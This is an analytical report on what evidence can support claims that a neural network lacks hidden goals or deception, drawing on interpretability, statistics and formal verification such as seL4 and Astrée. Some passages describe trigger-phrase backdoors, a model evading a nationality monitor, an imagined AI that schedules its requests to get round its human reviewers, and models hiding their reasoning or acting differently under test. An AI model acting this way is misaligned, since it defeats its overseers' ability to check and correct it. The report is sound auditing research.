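# What evidence can justify claiming that a neural network lacks a dangerous internal property

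## What it means to claim that a network lacks a property

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process sets. Its developers can use it for years without knowing how it produces its outputs. Developers and outside auditors still make claims about its internals, and some of the claims that matter most for safety are negative, such as that a language model has no hidden goal, that it has no mechanism for deceiving its operators, or that a game-playing program does not search ahead. An absence claim is a statement that a model lacks a specified property, over specified inputs and above a specified size of effect. A null result is a failure to find a property after searching for it. This report examines how far a null result can support an absence claim.

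It is easier to show that a network has a property than that it lacks one. One transcript in which a model lies to its operator to bring about some outcome establishes that the model can do this, but no single transcript establishes that it cannot, since it might lie in the next one. The claim that a model can lie this way is existential (at least one case exists), while the claim that it cannot is universal (it does not lie this way in any case).

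*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many tests it takes to show that a set of components is enough for a task and to show that no smaller set is. The study covered seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The researchers tested a set of heads by overwriting its outputs with those the same heads produce on a different prompt, then checking whether the model's answer changed to match. To show that some set of at most *k* heads is enough, they needed to find only one that works. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. To show that no smaller set is enough, they had to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all of a model's single heads took about 1,000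 interventions, and ruling out all of its pairs, which number 56,280 to 165,600 depending on the model, took between 100,000 and 300,000. Hidden goals would be harder to rule out, because there is no finite list of possible goals to test.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They concluded that such texts increasingly call for reviewable evidence that hidden objectives are absent, but that the evidence these texts accept comes mostly from documents and behavioural tests. They object that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it. They think behavioural tests are adequate for narrower matters, such as demographic bias, and they do not think the study of model internals is mature enough to supply the missing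 evidence on its own.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a formal version of the objection. If a model draws every distinction a weaker model draws, it can in principle copy the weaker model's behaviour exactly, and no evaluator who sees only behaviour can then tell them apart, however discerning the evaluator is. The theorem shows that such a copy exists but leaves open whether a given model could work it out. The problem can also arise when no model is hiding anything. Mahran and colleagues built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow the same probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. Testing inputs and outputs at that delay gives no evidence about which network is which, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

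### What there is to search inside a network

As a network processes an input, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in a piece of code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports finding both of these features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic.

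Networks appear to spread features across the numbers in the list instead of giving each feature its own number. A single number may therefore take part in many unrelated features, which makes it hard to search for a feature by reading the numbers one at a time. A list of a thousand numbers has only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between features.

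A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation list as a constant plus a sum of learned directions, called features, each multiplied by a strength. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features in use, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average are active at a given word or word fragment.

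A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the usual way to build one for deception. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers, record the activations, and train the probe to tell them apart. A circuit is a set of components that together perform part of the computation, such as the attention heads that pass along the name of a capital.

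All of these instruments lose information, and Mahran shows that this limits what a null result can establish. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, their activations must have differed, so the model represents them differently. If the readings agree, the activations may be the same, or they may differ in a way the probe does not measure. A probe can therefore establish that a distinction is absent only if it preserves all the information in the representation it reads. A one-direction probe does not, because it misses every other direction, and neither does a sparse autoencoder, because its reconstruction is approximate.

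### The four parts of an absence claim

The claim "the model has no hidden goal" is too vague to check as stated. It leaves open what counts as a hidden goal, which situations the claim covers, how much influence a goal must have to count, and how anyone looked for one.

A claim that a network lacks a property applies only to the inputs examined, unless an argument extends it to others. For example, Smith and colleagues discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears in the prompt. An auditor who never types the phrase will find no misbehavior, and that result will be accurate for every input the auditor tried. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but only for properties that someone can define mathematically.

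*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection procedure for patients with bleeding veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The data could support a claim that the difference was probably no bigger than that, but not that there was none. Similarly, an auditor who finds no sign of a hidden goal can't conclude that there is none, and should report the smallest influence of such a goal that the search would have detected.

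There is a mathematical reason to insist on a threshold. In the theory of He and colleagues, certifying a claim about a network takes on average at least log(1/α)/D\* trials, where α is the tolerated error rate and D\* is the information per trial that separates the actual network from the nearest network for which the claim would be false. If α is 5%, the numerator is about 3, so a D\* of 0.01 means an average of at least 300 trials. If the claim is that some effect is exactly zero, there are generally networks arbitrarily close to the actual one for which it is false, such as one with an effect of a billionth. D\* is then zero, and no finite number of trials is enough. A claim that the effect is below 1% can be certified with a finite number of trials if the true effect is comfortably smaller, but the number rises steeply as the effect approaches 1%. For the circuit claims that He and colleagues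 audited, halving the gap between effect and threshold quadrupled the number of trials needed.

The claim should also describe the search, including what access the searchers had, which tools they used and for how long, and what share of the inputs, components or concepts they covered. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on activations from one point, halfway through the model. Someone who read through every feature in those autoencoders would have searched only that point, and could only infer what the other layers contain. A usable claim of absence might be that auditors with full access to the weights spent three weeks using named methods to search a random sample of last month's coding sessions for any undisclosed aim that changes more than 1% of answers, and found none. This is far less reassuring than "no hidden goal", but it lets a reader judge how strong the evidence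 is.

### Concepts, mechanisms and dispositions

The remaining part of the claim is the property, and this is where it is easiest to test one thing and claim another. The property may be a representation, such as a concept of deception, or a mechanism, such as a procedure that searches through future moves. It may also be a disposition, which is a tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances, such as deceiving operators when doing so would be advantageous.

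Any capable language model represents deception, because it needs to in order to summarise a fraud trial or follow the plot of *Othello*. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into them, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. "The model has no deception feature" is therefore the wrong claim to make. If a search found no such feature in a modern model, the sensible inference would be that the search had failed.

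Mechanisms are closer to what people worry about, but ruling out one mechanism does not rule out the behaviour. He et al. trained 30 small networks on the same task to 100% accuracy. By one threshold, ten networks carried the answer in two internal units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. An auditor who knew what the solution looked like in one network and failed to find it in another would learn little about what the second network can do.

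Most safety claims concern dispositions. Smith and colleagues use a scale from research on animals to specify which one they mean. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum that plays dead is executing a conditioned response. A poker player bluffs to influence an opponent's beliefs, and would act differently if the opponent seemed to believe something else. Only this last kind, tactical deception, is the strategic deception they want a detector to catch, and it is hard to distinguish from a conditioned response. They discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second model. Its reward favours certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This may be a plan to fool the monitor or only a conditioned response. Finding out requires varying the situation and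 checking whether the behaviour changes with what the model could know about its audience.

A network can have a disposition without having a distinct internal structure that corresponds to it. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but is not required. Their extreme case is a giant lookup table of stored answers, some of them deceptive by any outside standard. A classifier could not predict which answers are deceptive from how the table stores them. Nobody builds assistants this way, and Smith and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether real models have a consistent internal mechanism that operates whenever they deceive.

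Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, has given a reason to expect that they might not. He argues that whether deceiving the operators would advance a system's objectives is a fact about the world, and that a general problem-solver is by its nature good at finding and using such facts. He imagines an AI that designs experiments for a laboratory run by people and has been trained to drop any line of thought that resembles deception. Long sets of instructions come back late because people are reviewing them, and the AI treats the delay as an obstacle. Its direct attempts to analyse the delay stall whenever they touch on the reviewers, so it uses a technique that has worked elsewhere and restates the problem as an abstract graph, with nodes for the operators and weights for how carefully each one checks. It searches the graph for a way to avoid the delay and finds that it should send the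 request on a particular weekday, after a dozen or so much smaller ones. Every step is ordinary problem-solving of the kind also used for strategy games or network routing, and the trained block on deceptive thoughts is never triggered because it has never had to operate on graphs.

If this is right, a search can correctly find no deceptive part in a network that is still disposed to deceive. Soares calls the story fanciful, and as a thought experiment it gives no evidence of how often real systems would behave this way. The graph in the story does contain a model of how vigilant each operator is, which a tool could detect if it could recognise such models in any format. But a good assistant also models the people it works with, for harmless reasons, so the tool would constantly raise false alarms.

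A more practical reply for present systems is that models which deceive strategically mostly state the intention in their written reasoning. Smith and colleagues noted this in late 2025, and explained that these models struggle to carry out a complicated plan without writing it down. Auditors can therefore look for deception in the written reasoning, whether or not the model has a dedicated deceptive component. This may stop working, because models can do more and more within a single pass through the network, and could learn to encode their reasoning or stop using natural language for it. Soares accepts that people could in principle understand a system well enough to see its harmless habits of thought combining in a harmful direction, but he thinks this takes much more mastery than spotting a deceptive component.

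### What a null result is worth

If finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking for it and not finding it must make the hypothesis less probable, because the probability before looking is a weighted average of the probabilities after the two possible outcomes. Bayes's rule gives the size of the decrease. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Altman and Bland used as a paper title, is good advice to readers of small trials, but it is false if taken literally, as the philosopher Elliott Sober has argued. Sober's charitable reading is that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence.

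Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the model has the property. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the search, the probability that it finds the property when the property is there. Suppose for now that the search never raises a false alarm. A null result can then come about in two ways. Either the property is present and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or the property is absent, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that the property is present after a null result is the first divided by the sum of both:

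P(present | null) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

For a prior probability of 10%, the rule gives these values:

| Sensitivity of the search | Probability that the property is present after a null result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 0.55% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.1% | 0.10% |

If a network has a 10% chance of having the property before a search, a null result from a search that catches nine cases in ten leaves a risk of about 1 in 90. Lowering the risk to 0.1% takes a sensitivity of about 99.1%. This is because a null result multiplies the odds of presence by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the sensitivity. Odds of 1 to 9 have to become odds of 1 to 999, so the miss rate can be at most 9/999, or 0.9%. The sensitivity needed to reach 0.1% also depends on the starting probability, rising to 99.9% if that probability is 50% and falling to about 90% if it is 1%. Two people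 who agree on every detail of an audit can therefore disagree about its conclusion because they started with different probabilities, and the audit cannot resolve that disagreement.

False alarms weaken a null result further. If the search detects the property in a fraction *f* of the models that lack it, a null result multiplies the odds that the property is present by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). The octreotide trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount that mattered and, by the usual convention, the same chance if they did not differ at all. The factor is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the null result, which the researchers took to show that the treatments were equal, gave no evidence for either possibility over the other. Searches inside networks can have high false alarm rates. He et al. found that the common practice of estimating a circuit's accuracy on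 100 prompts and drawing a conclusion directly from the estimate leads researchers to accept claims that are false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

All of this assumes that the search's sensitivity, *s*, is known. A reply to Sober suggests that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" may mean that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence, because the likelihoods behind it have no objective basis. If an auditor guesses that a search is 99% sensitive, the final probability is only as good as that guess. Researchers can instead measure sensitivity on models trained to have a known property, such as the 56 models in the AuditBench benchmark.

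Soares's argument can be included in the formula as a limit on sensitivity. If only a fraction *q* of the models disposed to deceive have a separate deceptive part, a search for that part can be at most *q* sensitive to the disposition. With *q* at 80%, a flawless search that finds nothing lowers a prior of 10% only to 2.2%. Reaching the 0.1% target would require more than 99% confidence that deception has a separate part.

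### Several searches and a shared blind spot

Running several searches can make up for the weakness of one if they miss for unrelated reasons. Their miss rates then multiply, so two searches with 90% sensitivity have a combined sensitivity of 99%, and three have 99.9%. If the probability that the network has the property was 10% beforehand, three null results would lower it to about 0.01%. Combining weak studies has worked in medicine. Altman and Bland report that only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack showed a significant effect, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Each trial had its own patients, so the chance errors were independent and pooling averaged them out.

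Now suppose that the three searches are still 90% sensitive each, but that 8% of the models with the property have it in a form that none of the three can detect. Further searches of the same sort soon catch almost all the other cases, but never these. With a prior of 10%, the probability that a model has the property is about 1.1% after one null result and 0.9% after three, and a hundred more such searches would barely lower it. To reach 0.1%, the shared blind spot must be smaller than about 0.9% of models with the property, however many searches are run.

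Mahran proves the corresponding result for monitors that either can or cannot tell two situations apart. Adding a monitor to a group lets the group distinguish more exactly when the new monitor separates some pair of situations that none of the existing ones can. Two monitors that draw the same distinctions therefore count as one, and a group can distinguish more than its best member if the members miss different distinctions. Real instruments fit this model only approximately, since features in superposition are separable only up to some interference, but an auditor can still use the criterion to ask whether a proposed extra search would separate situations that the existing searches cannot.

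Separate tests can easily share a blind spot, since two teams may use the same sparse autoencoder, try the same library of prompts, or look only at the middle layers. For deception, the examples used to build detectors are a deeper source of shared blind spots. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The existing examples come mostly from models that were instructed to play a role or trained to react to a cue. A detector built on these examples may still work on strategic deception, and the paper does not rule this out. But if one such detector misses strategic deception, every other detector built on the same examples may well miss it too, and their null results would together look just like thorough checking.

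## Programs proved free of a class of errors

A proof avoids shared blind spots for the fault it addresses because it covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers have proved that sizeable working programs lack particular faults. Their methods are sound, meaning that they never pass a system that has the fault they check for. In Bayes's rule, the sensitivity *s* is then 100%, and a null result reduces the probability of the fault to zero, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

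### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the bare minimum, with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the C code does only what its specification allows.

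The specification describes in formal logic what each operation may do, but not how the kernel does it. The top-level specification allows the scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next, to choose any thread (a running piece of a program) that is ready, or an idle thread that does nothing. A more detailed specification requires the scheduler to search through queues in order of priority. The C code implements that search with linked lists and pointers.

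A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. To prove this, Klein and colleagues first defined which states of the specification correspond to which states of the program. They then showed that whenever two states correspond and the program takes a step, the specification allows a step to a state that corresponds to the program's new state. So if the two start in corresponding states, the specification can match every step the kernel takes, however long it runs. The team did this proof once between the two specifications and once between the detailed specification and the C code.

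People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every inference. The proof and its supporting libraries total 200,000 lines. They took about 20 person-years, 9 for tools and libraries and 11 for the proof work specific to seL4. Designing and coding the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Most of the proof work went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 of them, such as that each pointer the kernel might use leads to an object of the right type.

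The proof implies that the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or follow a null pointer, and that no malformed request can overflow its buffers. This holds whatever programs run on top of the kernel, even buggy or malicious ones.

The project also suggests how much ordinary use can miss. Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple typos, though often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The earlier work had found only a tenth of the defects now known to have been there, though it was not a systematic test campaign.

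Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code were correct. They relied on ordinary testing for some operations on the processor's memory caches. They did not model the timer, and proved only that the kernel responds correctly to each tick. They therefore proved that every call to the kernel finishes, but not how soon. They made some of these assumptions because of limited resources, and later work removed them. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that the compiled binary does what the C code means, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

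The specification itself is harder to check, since the proof carries any mistake in it over to the kernel. For example, the top-level specification always allows the scheduler to choose the idle thread, so a scheduler that never ran a user's program would satisfy it. The more detailed specification rules this out, but only because someone thought to write it that way. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that the top-level specification is much shorter than the code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice mistakes in it.

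### Astrée and the Airbus flight controls

An automatic tool can also prove that a program lacks a fault, if the fault is simple enough. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a program that reads C code without running it and looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contains no such errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on a desktop computer.

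Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which means running a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. The simplest description is an interval. Suppose a sensor reading *x* lies between 0 and 10, and a program computes *y* = *x* + 5 and then divides 100 by *y*. A tester would try some values of *x*, while an analyser adds 5 to the whole interval and finds that *y* lies between 5 and 15. Zero is not in that range, so the division is safe for every possible reading.

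Suppose that the program divides by *y* − *x*, which is always 5. An analyser that tracks only the two intervals must allow for the smallest *y* with the largest *x* and the reverse, so it computes a range from −5 to 15. Because that range contains zero, the analyser raises an alarm about an error that can never happen. The computed range is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every value that can occur and possibly some that cannot. The analyser can therefore raise false alarms, but it cannot miss a real error. For loops, it similarly looks for a range that another pass cannot enlarge. In one of the project's examples, a digital filter runs in an endless loop, and Astrée finds that its output always stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

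Soundness is easy to achieve, because an analyser that raised an alarm at every line would be sound, but precision is hard. According to the École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, and even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Astrée avoids most of these false alarms by using richer descriptions than intervals. One kind records limits on the difference between two variables, which settles the case of *y* − *x*. Others are designed for the filters common in control software.

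This precision depends on a narrow target. Astrée handles programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) describes how users adapt it further to one family of programs. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas explain that the company could not use the result until even the few initial false alarms had been eliminated. A successor to Astrée was applied to 1.6 million lines of Airbus code in which several processes run at once. After four years it could analyse all of this code, but with many alarms, according to *INS*, a page from France's national research agency (ANR).

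If a sound analyser reports no errors, that proves the program has none of the kind it checks for, but an error it reports may be a false alarm. In most searches inside a neural network, by contrast, a positive finding is strong evidence and a null result is weak evidence.

### How much testing can show

Testing can also support an absence claim, but only down to a certain failure rate. If each run fails with probability *p*, *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>. This drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* runs without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three", for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

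If the target is one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before one of them failed. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

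They also examined a possible shortcut, which is to record how quickly a program improves as engineers remove bugs, and extrapolate. One program in an earlier experiment failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

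Littlewood and Strigini came to the same view of testing in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They also asked whether other evidence, such as the system's structure or good engineering practice, could fill the gap. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to the levels they need. Butler and Finelli object to relying on redundant components, arguing that no feasible experiment can establish that the components fail independently at such low failure rates. Auditors who multiply the miss rates of several searches face the same difficulty, because multiplying assumes that the searches miss independently.

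Language models are in some ways easier to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli allow that testing can demonstrate very low failure rates when a system handles few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time, and a company can run millions of test prompts through a model in parallel. But by the rule of three, after *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on the expected number of failures in *N* real uses is 3*N*/*n*. To reduce that bound to one, the developer needs three times as many tests as there will be uses, and someone or something has to judge every answer correctly.

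The test runs must also resemble the real ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little optimistic, because a car that failed exactly that often would have a 37% chance of a clean run. The 95% upper confidence limit is three failures per million miles. The paper's main point is that even this holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the test runs about how the model behaves in real use.

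### Coverage and the unseen

Software testers often report code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that ran at least once during testing. Low coverage is good evidence that testing was inadequate, since a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that never ran. High coverage is much weaker evidence that testing was adequate. For example, a line that divides by *x* − 7 counts as covered once it has run with *x* = 3, but fails when *x* is 7.

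DeepXplore, a 2017 tool for testing neural networks, adapted code coverage into neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. The analogy is loose because an ordinary program skips some of its lines on any given run, whereas a standard network computes every unit on every input. Which units count as covered therefore depends on the threshold the tester chooses. A covered unit may also have been active for only one of the many features it takes part in.

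Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that neuron coverage tracks defects poorly. When they generated test inputs to raise coverage, the tests tended to expose fewer defects and the inputs looked less natural. So if an auditor reports activating 95% of a model's units, readers still know very little about how many of its faults the tests would reveal. Planting known faults, as in AuditBench, measures more directly how well a search finds them.

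The Good-Turing estimate is another way to estimate what testing has not reached. I. J. Good published it in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. It gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before, which is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing in 2018, treating program behaviours as an ecologist treats species. Suppose auditors sort 10,000 test conversations by type of behaviour and find 40 types that occurred only once. The chance that the next conversation shows a new type is then about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. If none of the conversations contained a failure, the first failure would be a new type, so 0.4% is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next conversation contains one.

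This estimate improves on coverage because it concerns what is still missing, but like the rule of three, it holds only if the next conversation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger phrase adds nothing to the count of rare types, so the estimate can approach zero while the behaviour is still there.

### Why Rice's theorem does not rule out proof

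Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a given property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, and Turing had shown that to be impossible. Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular complex programs, although it is sometimes read that way.

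The theorem concerns a single procedure that must work for every program. It is still sometimes possible to prove a property of one given program, as seL4 shows. Engineers get around the limit in several ways. In the seL4 project, people supplied the ideas for the proof and the computer only checked them. Astrée sometimes raises a false alarm because it cannot settle whether an error is possible. Both projects also restricted the kinds of programs they handled. The seL4 programmers avoided several common features of C to keep the proof manageable.

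A similar confusion arose over a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, who used computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, notes that popular accounts presented the paper as showing that complex AI cannot be free of unintended consequences. If that were correct, it would count against the whole established field of formal verification.

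A single pass through a neural network always finishes, and the network accepts a finite number of inputs. Undecidability is therefore not an obstacle here, since someone could in principle check every input. In practice there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of length ten. A practical proof has to cover huge groups of inputs at once, as interval analysis does.

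### What carries over to networks

A neural network is a program, and its code is fairly short because it mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. Engineers could use the methods above to prove that this code never divides by zero, or that it correctly computes the formula that defines the network. Neither proof would help establish whether the model has a hidden goal, because that depends on the weights, which the code treats as data.

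A proof about the weights needs a specification of what they should and should not do. The top-level specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines long and took about four person-months to write. Nobody has written an equivalent for a language model, and developers use training partly because they cannot write down the behaviour they want. Existing proofs about trained networks mostly concern narrower properties. *Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, describes tools that can prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a small region around a particular input.

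seL4's designers chose simple data structures and kept the parts separate so that the invariants would be manageable, which training does not do for a network. Even so, modest changes to seL4 took a lot of work to verify. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Further training can change every weight in a network at once, and a proof that depended on the old values would have to be redone.

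### The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world. In their scheme, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system's actions lead to effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability of harm under that model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that systems capable of catastrophic harm should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and that testing alone cannot show that a system meets those standards.

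Andrew Dickson objects that the proposal asks for a kind of guarantee that no engineered system has ever had. Proofs apply to systems of symbols. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars came with a proof that its code was free of certain design errors, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Proving that would have required an accurate model of the atmosphere, the terrain and every transistor. The modelling is much harder for the threats that worry people most. One of the proposal's examples is a machine that provably will not synthesise dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

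He thinks the specification is just as difficult. A proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would need a definition of misinformation, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. The proof would also need a model of everyone who might read the answer.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the world model needs to be a sound over-approximation, like Astrée's intervals, but does not need to be precise. A model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. For viruses, the paper suggests checking whether any protein that the virus codes for could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. The check would also raise false alarms, rejecting some useful gene therapies.

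The analogy with Astrée is helpful but incomplete. Astrée's ranges are sound because the C standard and the details of the machine define what each operation does. There is no comparable definition of what a protein does, so biologists would have to establish by experiment that the list of routes into a cell is complete. The specification has also narrowed from "causes no harm" to "does not infect". Dickson had pointed out that a DNA sequence might also do harm if someone inserted it into human cells with a gene-editing tool.

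Other critics are harsher. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared what the biological proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations of this kind are feasible. The commenter liked the plan to monitor systems after deployment, but thought it would be pointless for anyone with a real guarantee. That last objection seems too strong, because every guarantee, including seL4's, depends on assumptions, and a monitor can detect when one fails.

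Part of the dispute is about what failure rate the proposal aims for. Dickson takes its advocates to expect a rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow some probability of harm, and that the aim is a failure rate with a known limit. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows for this. A bound of 1% would be much easier to reach than a proof of complete safety, but the bound is valid only if the world model is valid, so aiming for a bound does not answer the objection about modelling.

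*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach but concedes that it suits chatbots poorly, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for areas where the science is well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In a grid, for example, the system could keep a simple backup controller. The verifier would then need to prove only that the AI's next few actions leave the grid in a state from which the backup can recover.

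Even where such a guarantee works, it would not show that the AI lacks a hidden goal. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the aim as secure containment and says the approach does not try to shape the AI's goals or thoughts. It suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. An AI trying to pass on a secret message could then only give that answer or none, which limits the message to one bit. Similarly, the proof about seL4 holds for both malicious and honest programs, so nobody has to find out which are which. An absence claim about the model's goals matters less where a guarantee like this is available, but the approach's defenders say it is not available for a general-purpose assistant.

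### Whether AI can make proof cheap

Little software comes with a proof, mainly because proofs have taken so much work, and AI may change that. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year, and predicts that automated verification will transform computer security. Provers have become much stronger since. However, miniF2F scores do not measure the labour needed to verify software. A direct measurement would compare the labour needed to verify similar systems with and without AI. The baseline without AI should be lower than the 20 person-years spent on seL4, because Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need only 6 with the tools they had already built.

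There is good reason to expect AI to greatly reduce the effort of verification. Finding a proof is hard, but a small, simple program can check it, so the AI that finds it need not be trustworthy. The seL4-specific proof took 11 person-years, compared with four months for the top-level specification, so nearly all of the effort went into the part that AI can safely take over. Hatfield-Dodds is sceptical of the larger proposal but broadly favours using AI to produce verified software.

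No checker can tell whether the specification captures what people meant. AI can help by generating surprising consequences of the specification for people to review, as *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes, but people still have to recognise which ones are wrong. People have a fairly clear idea of what they want from a kernel, but no one has yet defined "has no hidden goal" in a form that a prover could use.

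## A small transformer with a proved bound on its errors

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to pick the largest of four numbers, a task simple enough that everyone agrees on what a correct answer is. They proved a lower bound on how often each network answers correctly. They wanted to know whether understanding a network's mechanism makes such a proof shorter.

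Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and scores each of the 64 possible answers. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a single attention head and about 8,300 weights. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points.

### Running every input

There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to run them all. This gives each network's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, with about 13,000 wrong answers per network. Running every input would also expose any hidden trigger, since the trigger would have to be among the inputs.

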